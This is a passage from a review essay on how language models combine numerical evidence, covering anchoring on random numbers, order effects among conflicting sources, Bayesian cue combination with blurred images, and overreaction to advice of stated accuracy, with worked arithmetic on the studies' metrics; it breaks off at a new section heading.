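When the prompt included a random number and asked for a single answer, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. The prompt labeled the number as random, so this is hard to describe as use of evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices, and gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04. Formal tests detected no effect of the random numbers on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b. Jhang dropped these tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because a screening round had shown that they could correctly answer too many of the questions.

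The value of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b agrees with Bose's finding of no anchoring on known facts, but because of that screening, it doesn't show how the model would treat a random number when estimating an invented quantity. Jhang did not use invented quantities, and Bose did not compare random with reliable sources. A strong model may ignore random numbers in general, or only when it already has an answer. The difference matters for retrieved documents because people tend to search for figures they don't know, and the model may not know them either.

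A number stated as fact in the prompt can override what a model finds for itself. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in 123 short passages, each with 3 to 7 language errors. Yang told the models in some prompts that the passage had exactly two more errors than it really had, and in others that it had exactly two fewer. Switching from the low count to the high one, a difference of 4, changed the reported number of errors by 3.3 to 3.7 in two GPT and two Claude models, but by only 0.2 and 0.1 in two Gemini models.

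One passage given to GPT-4o had four errors. When the prompt gave no count, GPT-4o reported one genuine error, the word "theirselves". When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five wrong ones, four of them for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Yang doesn't call this anchoring in the psychological sense, because the models may simply have been following instructions. Either way, a model can produce supporting details to fit the number, so a plausible list of reasons is weak evidence that it worked the number out.

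### Do high figures pull more than low ones?

The anchoring index combines both directions, so it can't show whether a high anchor has more influence than a low one. Suppose that people who saw no anchor had given a median of 30 for the United Nations question. The anchor of 65 would then have raised the estimate by 15 out of a possible 35, a weight of 0.43, and the anchor of 10 would have lowered it by 5 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25. The index would still be 0.36. Comparing the two directions also requires the model's estimate without an anchor.

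Owusu and colleagues compared the effects of high and low anchors with a baseline that had no number. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence gave the slot machine's number, which a string of Xs replaced in the baseline. They averaged the nine options, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each, and measured how far this average shifted from the baseline as a share of the range of options. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors lowered the average by 14% of the range and high anchors raised it by 20%. The versions of Qwen and Llama without assistant training also shifted further upwards than downwards, but by smaller amounts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shifted further downwards (6%) than upwards (2%).

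A larger upward shift does not necessarily mean that a model gave the high anchor more weight. One of the questions has a true answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. A model that started from 27 and weighted both anchors equally would shift 1.8 times as far up as down, because the high anchor is 22 days from the truth and the low one only 12. In the three models with larger upward shifts, the ratio of upward to downward shift was between 1.2 and 1.4. If the other anchors had similar spacing and the models' estimates without an anchor were near the truth, the low anchors had slightly more influence relative to their distance from the truth.

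The choice of scale can even determine which anchor seems to have the stronger effect. In the same question, the true value of 27 days is 1.8 times the low anchor of 15, and the high anchor of 49 is about 1.8 times the true value, so the two anchors are almost equally far from it on a log scale. Suppose a model moves a fifth of the way towards the anchor on that scale. It answers 30.4 after the high anchor and 24.0 after the low one. The high anchor has the larger effect in days (3.4 against 3.0), but the low anchor has the larger effect as a share of its distance in days from the true value (0.25 against 0.16). On the log scale, the two effects are about equal. The gap in raw units grows as the anchors move further out. With a true value of 100 and anchors of 10 and 1,000, the same model would answer 63 and 158, a move of 37 units down or 58 up.

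Jhang's experiment avoids part of this problem because its two anchors are equally far from the true value on a log scale, and it includes an answer given without an anchor. Other experiments comparing high and low anchors could use the same design.

In the table of Yang's results, the first three columns of numbers give the average reported count minus the true count. The last two, calculated from those averages, give how far each model's count moved towards the stated number, as a share of the distance between that number and the model's count when no number was stated.

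| Model | No count stated | Told 2 too many | Told 2 too few | Share moved to high count | Share moved to low count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | +2.00 | −1.74 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | +2.00 | −1.29 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | +1.98 | −1.63 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | +1.85 | −1.68 | 1.17 | 0.93 |

All four models followed the high count more closely than the low one. This may be because the low count was further from what each model reported on its own. GPT-5.4's own count was higher than even the "high" one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the fairest comparison, because its own count was nearly right and the two stated counts were about equally far from it. It still moved further towards the high one. The task may also favour high counts. A model can reach a high count by reporting doubtful errors, as GPT-4o did, but to reach a low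 one it has to leave out errors it has already found. This difference does not arise when a model reads two conflicting survey figures.

Studies of models' internal workings have found no sign of a separate mechanism for high numbers. Owusu and colleagues looked for the internal connections that carry an anchor's effect. They ran the prompt without a number, kept its internal signals in a selected set of connections, and replaced all the other signals with those from a run with an anchor. They then measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer over the anchor remained. Sets of connections selected using low anchors worked almost as well for high anchors, and vice versa. About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same. The location of the effect varied more between models than between high and low anchors. It was concentrated in earlier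 layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues, using ten questions, also found the effect in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Shared connections could still carry a stronger signal in one direction, so these findings don't show whether high and low anchors shift estimates equally.

No study seems to have tested the asymmetry with conflicting documents by placing the same source's figure above the others in one trial and below them in another. Anyone who runs this test will have to choose a scale, as the car figures show. A model that averaged the logarithms of 40, 46 and 70 would weight the three documents equally and answer 50.5. Its Source Preference Index would be 0.28 for the document with 70 but 0.42 for the document with 40, and a researcher who expected 0.33 for both might conclude that the model gives less weight to high figures.

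### Asking for several estimates

One proposed remedy is to ask for several estimates and combine them. People can improve their accuracy by averaging their own guesses, because some of the errors cancel. A model that lists five estimates in one response may not benefit in the same way, because it writes each estimate with the earlier ones already in its context.

Jhang asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was, and took the weighted average. For random anchors, this reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. These are descriptive averages, and the planned formal test for gpt-oss-120b did not cover this change.

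Both changes may occur because a list of five estimates tends to include the anchor as one candidate. A model that would otherwise repeat the anchor has to put some weight on other numbers, and one that would otherwise ignore it now includes it. If one of the five estimates is the anchor and all five have equal weight, the index would be about 0.2. Jhang does not claim to have found the cause.

A later experiment by Jhang suggests that asking a model for weights affects its error more than using those weights to average its estimates. The models had to work out a probability from a base rate and the accuracy of a test, so each problem had an exact answer. Asking for weights as well as five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Once a model had produced both, the error differed by only 0.05 points between the weighted average and a plain average. Compared with asking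 for a single answer, asking for estimates and weights raised the error by 5.46 points. It lowered the error by 5.76 points on a different task, which presented the same facts as success rates or as failure rates, but most of that improvement came from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

A format that weakens the influence of a random number may also weaken the influence of good evidence. Jhang tested this separately by asking models to estimate how likely one option in an everyday decision was to be the better one for a person. Some prompts included a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed that person's circumstances. Asking for five estimates reduced the effect of this advice in gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In gpt-oss-120b, the same format increased the influence of a random number on another task.

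## The first figure and the last: effects of order

The order in which a model receives documents carries no information about car ownership, so it should not change the estimate. A change caused only by the order is a position effect. It is a primacy effect if earlier sources gain influence and a recency effect if later ones do. Suppose three documents report figures of 40, 46 and 70, and a model gives a weight of 0.5 to whichever figure comes last and 0.25 to each of the others. It would answer 56.5 if the 70 came last and 49 if the 40 did.

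Studies of order have rarely asked models for an estimate. Most ask for a choice between answers.

### A written summary against a series of numbers

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave models a written summary and a series of numbers that supported opposite predictions. The numbers were artificial readings, one per minute, of a risk between 0 and 1. The models had to predict whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5.

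Carletti and colleagues built each series backwards from the value to be predicted. They set that value 0.35 to 0.45 above or below the threshold, so that it was clearly high or clearly low, and then generated the 16 readings that led up to it. Each step combined a fixed slope of up to 0.05 in either direction with a random change that had a standard deviation of 0.05. A program summarized each series by describing where it started, how steeply it rose or fell, whether it crossed the threshold and where it ended, without giving any of the readings. To create a conflict, the researchers paired the numbers from one series with the summary of another that had the opposite answer.

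They built four kinds of conflict and varied which source came first in each:

| Setting | The two sources | Correct source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conflict | Summary and numbers for the same period | The summary in some tests, the numbers in others |
| Dates | Summary and numbers for different periods | The newer one |
| Reliability | Summary and numbers for the same period, but half the readings are missing or a note describes the summary's data as partly corrupted | The one without the flaw |
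| Forecast | A summary or numbers, plus an external tool's forecast of the next reading | The summary or numbers |

Each setting had 2,000 instances, half with the answer "high" and half with "low". The seven open-weight models were four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All are small by 2026 standards. Each model's answer was the letter, A or B, to which it assigned the higher probability.

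Given only the correct source, the models were nearly always right, so most errors under conflict came from following the wrong source. In the plain conflict, almost every model was more accurate when the correct source came last. The models also favoured certain sources regardless of order. Qwen3 favoured the numbers at every size, and in several conditions its larger versions were right less than half the time when the summary was correct. Llama and Mistral favoured text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma was the most balanced.

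Nothing in a plain-conflict prompt shows which source is correct, so "accuracy" there only measures how often a model follows each source. Carletti and colleagues report that text gained much more from coming last than numbers did. But with two sources and two answers, a model that stops following one source starts following the other. Suppose a model follows the summary 10% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes last. It then follows the numbers 70% of the time when they come first and 90% when they come last. Both gain 20 percentage points, and text gains more only in proportion, because it starts lower.

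The forecast setting produced the largest failures. Qwen3 and Gemma often had an accuracy close to zero when the observations came first and the incorrect forecast last. Accuracy improved substantially when the order was reversed. Llama and Mistral followed the forecast much less. The models had no record of the tool's past errors, but they had reason to doubt the forecast because it differed from the true next value by at least 0.5, ten times the size of a typical random step.

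### Newer data and later text

Position effects are easy to confuse with a preference for newer data. In an email thread or a set of quarterly reports, the last figure is often the newest, and newer data may deserve more weight. A model that favours the last figure in such a prompt might be responding to its date or only to its position.

Carletti and colleagues separated the effects of date and position by giving both sources timestamps and putting the newer one first in some prompts and last in others. In one example, a patient's readings rise from 0.74 at 14:02 to 0.96 at 14:09, while a summary of 14:26 to 14:33 ends at a low level. The question is about 14:34. Most models followed the newer source much more consistently than they had followed either source when there were no timestamps. They still did better when the newer source came last, so date and position both had an effect. Gemma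 was accurate in either order.

Following the newer source is right in this task because the risk changes quickly. Random steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 a minute add up to a standard error of 0.25 after 25 minutes, compared with 0.05 after one. If we ignore any trend and treat the summary as giving an exact level, inverse-variance weighting gives the older source a weight of only 0.04. Car ownership, by contrast, changes slowly. If two surveys each have a standard error of 4 points and ownership drifts by about 1 point a year, a survey that is a year newer should get only 0.515 of the weight. The newer source was always correct in the experiment, so the results don't show whether models would adjust for how quickly a quantity changes or just prefer the latest date.

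The models followed dates more consistently than signs that a source was unreliable. Carletti and colleagues conclude that reliability is the weaker cue, but the two cues were not equally informative. In one example from the reliability setting, four of eight readings are missing and the rest are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16. The summary ends at a high level, and the correct answer is "high". Missing readings make a series less precise without making the remaining readings wrong, so a careful reader might well have answered "low". The note about corrupted data is a better reason to distrust a source than missing readings are.

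### Three statements in a long document

The prompts in that experiment were short. Kurfalı and Östling (2025) tested longer ones in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hiding three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, the statements named Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country. No answer was correct, so the test measured only which one a model chose. Across 1,764 combinations, they varied the order of the statements, their positions in the document and how often each was repeated. Repetition strongly affected the choice, as a later section explains.

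They report a basic effect of position, which applies when all three statements stand together at the beginning, and a correction for each other layout. Multiplying the two shows how many times as likely a model was to choose the third statement as the first, when each appeared once:

| Model | Together at the beginning | Spread evenly | Together at the end | Spaced out near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
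| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 6.0 | 25 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.12 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 7.3 | 15 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

The paper's abstract describes a strong bias towards recency, while its discussion finds no general recency effect, and the results give both descriptions some support. The models showed no shared preference in the first column or in three other layouts, where the statements were in the middle or spaced out near the beginning. But seven of the eight models favoured the third statement when the statements were spread evenly, and all eight did when they were spaced out near the end. Kurfalı (2026) gave a similar reading in a later talk, *Conflict Blindness*, describing no universal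 rule but usually a gain for statements at the very end. The question came after the document, so the third statement may have benefited from being close to the question rather than from being the last of the three.

The results also depend on the method of measurement. The figures in the table come from the probabilities of the three names. When Kurfalı and Östling used the models' written answers instead, the basic effect for the third statement in Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.12 to 51, reversing its direction. For two small OpenAI models, they had only written answers, which were less favourable to late statements. GPT-4.1-nano was 0.15 times as likely to choose the third statement as the first when the statements were spread evenly, and 0.34 times as likely when they were spaced out near the end. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were about 0.03 and 2.3.

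In a trial with 50 documents, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually did not commit to one answer. Position can't affect a model's choice if the model doesn't make one, but it might if the user insisted on a single answer.

### Counting two thousand items

Averaging should draw on every source, so choosing one statement is a poor model of it. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) uses a closer task. Fifteen models were given a long list of short texts and asked which of two labels applied to more of them, such as whether "java" more often meant the programming language or the island. In the main test, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other. Chen and colleagues used only items that two models had classified correctly when given them one at a time, and presented each set in seven types of order.

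The models were generally most accurate when all the majority items came first. They were often less accurate than with a random order when these items came last, and especially when they came in the middle. The gap between the best and worst order was at least 40 percentage points in every model, and about 90 in Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Picking the best and worst of seven orders slightly exaggerates these gaps, because chance variation adds to them. Putting the majority first also improved accuracy when there were only 100 items.

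Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that counted only the first 200 would always be right if the majority came first and always wrong if it came last. If the items were in random order, it would be right about 92% of the time, so a test with shuffled items could easily miss the problem. Telling three of the models to process every item, or to count in groups and add up the results, did not consistently help.

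Traces are an incomplete record of what a model computes, but these traces fit the errors well. They also suggest that this primacy effect occurs because the model stops early, which is much less likely with three short documents.

### Contrary results

A model can favour the first source even when there are only two short ones. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short passages that recommended different project-management terms, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Depending on the version, the passages had neutral headings or came from an official guideline and a more recent team update.

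Fitch swapped both the order of the passages and which passage recommended which word, then averaged over all four combinations. Swapping the order alone would not have isolated the effect of position, because the model might simply be more likely to output the word "Waterfall". With figures, the equivalent precaution is to have each source give the higher number in half of the tests.

The first passage had the advantage in all ten versions of the wording. If a model had no other reason to prefer either word, the effect would raise the first word's share of their combined probability from 50% to between 54% and 71%, depending on the version. The effect was larger when the two passages used identical sentences except for the recommended word. The way the prompt described the sources had a stronger effect, about four times as large when Fitch compared the two directly. The experiment used only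 13 pairs of words and one small model.

Two other studies found no effect of position. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier yes-or-no judgements in a conversation affect its next one. Of the 50 earlier judgements, all about other pieces of code, five were mostly "no" and the other 45 were evenly balanced between yes and no. The five changed the average rate of "no" answers by 36 percentage points when they came at the start, 39 at the end and 38 when spread throughout. The differences between positions were well within chance. This part of the study covered only GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, with 21 test items.

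*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked for position effects in summaries of public comments. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 comments on each of two topics, and a separate model scored how well the summary represented each comment. The scores did not consistently rise or fall with a comment's position in the list.

### What could explain the differences

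The effect of order probably depends partly on the length of the text. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) put a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked models questions about it. They measured length as a share of the context window, the largest amount of text a model can read at once. When the text filled up to about half the window, the six open-weight models did better with passages at either end than in the middle. In longer texts, the advantage of the beginning faded, while the advantage of the end remained.

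This fits some of the results from Kurfalı and Östling. Their documents were about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which filled most of Gemma-2-27B's 8,000-token window. That model strongly favoured the third statement when the statements were spread evenly. The same documents filled only about 5% of the window of Llama-3.3-70B, which favoured the first. But Llama-3.1-8B has the same large window and favoured the third, so relative length can't be the whole explanation.

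Veseli and colleagues also found that when a model could correctly answer a simpler question about a passage, the passage's position mattered much less for questions that required reasoning. Many position effects in long texts may therefore come from the model failing to find a passage rather than giving it too little weight. A model that reads three short documents on car ownership should have no trouble finding all three figures.

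Carletti and colleagues found recency, while Fitch found primacy. Both used short prompts, so length doesn't explain the difference, but the form of the sources might. Fitch's effect was strongest when the passages were identical apart from one word, whereas a paragraph and a column of readings have almost no wording in common. The models also differed, and no experiment has tested both kinds of source on the same model. Until one does, the direction of the effect for three similar web pages is hard to predict.

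Position had less chance to matter in the two tasks that produced null results. A summary can include several views, so comments don't compete for a single answer. Many comments also make the same point, so a summary can represent the 700th comment well because the model picked up its content from the 20th. In Temkit's main experiment, a history of 5 mostly negative or mostly positive judgements had about as much effect as a history of 50. If a few examples can produce the full shift, it is less surprising that their position makes no difference.

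### From choices to estimates

Large position effects on choices can come from small changes in weight. Suppose that the observations in the forecast setting point to a risk of 0.9 and the tool predicts 0.1. If a model gives the forecast a weight of w, its implied estimate is

0.9 − 0.8w,

which is below 0.5 whenever w is greater than 0.5. A model with a weight of 0.45 on the forecast would answer "high" every time and have an accuracy of 100%. With a weight of 0.55, it would answer "low" every time and have an accuracy of zero. Moving the forecast from first to last place could therefore change accuracy from perfect to zero while changing the estimate only from 0.54 to 0.46. An accuracy near zero doesn't show that the model ignored the observations.

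Order can also change the estimate without changing which source the model chooses. If a source has a weight of 0.9 when it comes last and 0.6 when it comes first, the model chooses it both times, but the estimate moves by almost a third of the distance between the sources. Gemma's stable accuracy in the dates setting is therefore weak evidence that its estimates would be stable too.

Asking a model to choose between two answers also brings complications that asking for an estimate avoids. In the plain conflict, switching the order of the answer options or which letter stood for "high" changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points and Qwen3-14B's by an average of 5 to 6 points.

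*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an effect of question order, not source order, on numerical estimates. GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated the likelihood of the evidence before or after their prior and final probabilities. Anyone who tests the order of sources should therefore ask for the estimate at the same point each time, preferably before asking the model to rate the sources.

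## Sources whose reliability is known or stated

Most of the experiments on order gave the model little information about how accurate each source was, so nobody could calculate how much weight each one deserved. Two research teams have made that calculation possible and compared models with an ideal Bayesian observer, a formula that combines a prior with new evidence and weights each by its reliability. One team blurred images, and the model had to judge how far to trust them. The other team told the model how often an adviser was right.

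### Text and blurred images

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, describe BayesBench, a set of four tasks adapted from psychology in which a model gives a numerical estimate rather than making a choice. The model estimates the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, or the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The duration task uses only text, while the other three use text, an image or both.

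Ma and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. They told the models to answer without reasoning first, but they couldn't turn off GPT-5 Mini's reasoning, so they set it to its lowest level. Each prompt also showed recent trials with the model's own answers, from which the model could form a prior about the usual range.

Blur reduces the weight an image should get. Suppose a model's typical error in placing the marker is 0.05 from the text and 0.05 from the image. The two readings should then get equal weight, and their average has an error of 0.035. If blur doubles the image error to 0.10, inverse-variance weighting cuts the image's weight to 0.2, and the combined error is 0.045. A model that kept the weights equal would have an error of 0.056, which is worse than the 0.05 it would get from the text alone.

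Ma and colleagues estimated the size of these errors from the answers a model gave when it had only the text or only the image. They then compared its answers to the combined prompt with three rules:

- Equal weighting takes the plain average of the text-only and image-only answers.
- Linear regression finds the weight, between 0 and 1, that best reproduces the model's combined answers. It describes what the model did.
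- Bayes-optimal fusion uses inverse-variance weights. It describes what the model should have done.

They calculated the Bayes-optimal rule in two ways. The simpler version uses only the variance of the model's answers. This can be misleading, because a model that always answers 0.5 has no variance but may have a large error. The other uses the true values to correct each set of answers for systematic bias, and it allows for errors that the text and image readings share.

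The efficiency ratio is the error of the Bayes-optimal rule divided by the model's error. A ratio of 1 means the model combined the sources as well as the rule does, and a lower ratio means it did worse.

GPT-5 Mini did much worse on the path task, although it read the text almost perfectly. Its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If the two errors are independent, the correct weight for the image is 0.0025, but the image still influenced the model's answers when it had both sources. Even a weight of 0.1 on the image would raise the error from 0.010 to 0.022, an efficiency ratio of 0.46. Moderately wrong weights did little harm in the car example because the sources there differed less in accuracy.

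The comparison assumes that a model reads the text as well with an image as without one. Ma and colleagues attribute GPT-5 Mini's near-perfect text score to reasoning that they could not switch off. If the image led the model to reason less, it read the text less well, and the error may not come from how it weighted the text and image.

Llama-4 Maverick had a lower error than the Bayes-optimal rule. This is possible because the rule is only the best weighted average of two separate answers, while a model given both sources at once can use one to interpret the other. A random forest (a statistical method that can fit curves and interactions) reproduced the model's combined answers better than any weighted average did, which supports this explanation. Llama-4 Maverick was also the only model whose accuracy was highest with both sources on all three tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved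 on two of the three.

### Do the weights move in the right direction?

Ma and colleagues also measured whether a model adapts when conditions change. Their Bayesian Consistency Score treats each estimate as a weighted average of the current input and the model's prior. They tested five changes that should each increase the weight of the prior: blurring the images by a constant amount, blurring them increasingly over the session, showing a longer history of trials, stating the range of the last ten observations, and telling the model that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer.

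For each change, a model scores +1 if the prior's weight rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if the prior's weight exceeds 0.9, since the observation then has almost no effect on its estimate. With five changes in each of three tasks, the total ranges from −15 to +15.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
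| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

GPT-5 Mini has the highest total despite its poor efficiency on the path task. This is possible because the score counts only the direction of a change, so a model can shift its weights the right way every time and still have the wrong weights. For the two blur conditions, Ma and colleagues calculated the score from images alone, so it shows whether a model relied more on its prior but not whether it relied more on the text. In a separate analysis of the balance between text and image in the line-ratio task, many of the models gave the image less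 weight when it was blurred.

The scores also vary a lot between tasks. Qwen2.5 VL 32B got the maximum score on marker positions but a negative one on line ratios, so it seems unlikely to have a general way of handling uncertainty. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall BayesBench score, which averages accuracy, efficiency and consistency.

Stating a range strongly affected the models' estimates, and the errors grew when Ma and colleagues deliberately stated a biased one. The models used the range as information about the quantity, which is reasonable if the range is unbiased.

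Weights inferred this way are uncertain because a model's separate answers are noisy. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) fits weights for text and image evidence in questions about documents. One model's weight for text was 0.83 when fitted to individual examples and 0.97 when fitted to group averages.

### A figure with a margin of error

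In BayesBench, the text and the image always show the same quantity, so they conflict only when the model misreads one of them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately makes them conflict. The image shows a marker as a blob on a ruled line, at six levels of width and noise, and the text gives an interval for the marker's position. In the conflict trials, the two differ by 0.05 or 0.10, and in 39% of those trials the position in the image lies outside the interval.

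Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval. An average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often meant that a model copied the text in most trials and read the image in the rest.

A model that copies one source or the other at random loses the benefit of averaging, even if its average weight on each source is correct. Suppose two independent sources each have a standard error of 4. Averaging them gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.8. Copying one at random, with equal probability, also gives each source an average weight of 0.5, but the standard error is still 4.

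The interval's width also can't be recovered from a copied midpoint. "Between 38 and 42" and "between 20 and 60" both have a midpoint of 40, although the narrower interval suggests a much more precise source. A model could still respond to the width by copying the midpoints of narrow intervals more often, but detecting this would require comparing many trials.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing error margins. No study seems to have given a model several written figures with different standard errors and checked whether halving a standard error quadruples the figure's relative weight. The experiment in the next section adds statistical detail to one of four sources, but the statistics are invented.

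### An adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then gave it another language model's answer, along with that model's stated accuracy on such questions, and asked for a final choice. The stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other model was fictional, and the researchers set its answers to agree with the first model's, contradict them or be blank.

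The model answered by choosing an option, and Kumaran and colleagues also measured its confidence in each option. They defined confidence as the probability the model assigned to an option, adjusted to match how often the model was right. This let them compare the model's confidence in its original choice before and after the advice.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal change in confidence. Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer, which is odds of 3 to 1 in favour. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time contradicts it, that is evidence of 4 to 1 against the answer, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the model's confidence should fall to 3/7, or about 43%. If the same adviser agrees, the odds become 12 to 1 and confidence should rise to about 92%.

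In Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, contrary advice moved confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount, while supporting advice moved it by 1.10 times that amount. These figures come from prompts that hid the model's first answer. The model changed its answer more often when the adviser was described as more accurate, so it did use the stated accuracy.

### What the ratio of 2.58 means

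Kumaran and colleagues divided the actual change by the ideal change in each trial and averaged the ratios. The ratio cannot be 2.58 in every trial, because confidence cannot fall below zero. The table shows the calculation for a model that starts at 0.75 confidence and receives contrary advice.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal confidence | Ideal fall | Confidence after a fall 2.58 times as large | Largest possible ratio |
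|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 | – | undefined |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 9.0 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.32 | −0.08 (impossible) | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.54 (impossible) | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.75 | −1.19 (impossible) | 1.0 |

Trials in which the ideal change was small must therefore raise the average a lot. If a model is 99% confident and an adviser with an accuracy of 60% disagrees, the model's confidence should fall by only half a percentage point. If it fell to 90% instead, the ratio of actual to ideal change would be about 18.

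The ratios also exaggerate the contrast between contrary and supporting advice. For example, a model might overrate all advice equally, treating an adviser who is 80% accurate (odds of 4 to 1) as if the odds were 16 to 1. If its confidence starts at 0.95, contrary advice lowers it to 0.54 instead of the ideal 0.83, a drop 3.3 times as large as it should be. Supporting advice raises it to 0.997 instead of the ideal 0.987, a rise 1.3 times as large as it should be. The second ratio is smaller because the model's confidence had little room to rise.

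Kumaran and colleagues don't think a ceiling explains the weak effect of supporting advice in these trials, and some of their other evidence supports this view. They fitted a regression to four-option questions, using a confidence scale with no upper limit, and contrary advice had a coefficient of 3.13 against 1.66 for supporting advice. However, the regression did not measure the strength of the two kinds of advice on the same scale. Another reason for doubt is that when the prompt hides the model's first answer, it reads the same whether the advice is contrary or supporting, so the model can't detect a contradiction without working out its answer again. It seems likely that part of the asymmetry is real and part comes from the ratio.

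The overreaction does not depend on the ratio. An ideal observer gives up its answer when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. For advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, Gemma 3 12B should therefore have switched when its confidence was below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 respectively. Instead, it switched more often than not below 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. The prompt described 50% accuracy as random chance, yet the model treated such an adviser roughly as it should have treated one who was right 77% of the time.

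Averages of differences are also easier to interpret than averages of ratios. The last four columns of the next table give the model's final confidence in its original answer minus the ideal confidence.

| Model | Ratio, contrary advice | Ratio, supporting advice | No advice, first answer hidden | No advice, first answer shown | Contrary advice, first answer hidden | Contrary advice, first answer shown |
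|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice left all three models about 30 points less confident than they should have been. In GPT-4o, about half of that shortfall also appeared without advice, so the advice probably did not cause all of it.

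A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did not follow the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no detectable difference.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), by contrast, reports that every model it tested changed its probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires, though larger models came closer. Those models had not been trained to act as assistants. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, which would be consistent with the difference in results. But their study gave models another party's answer to the question as evidence, and models may treat that differently from other kinds of evidence.

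### The model's own earlier answer

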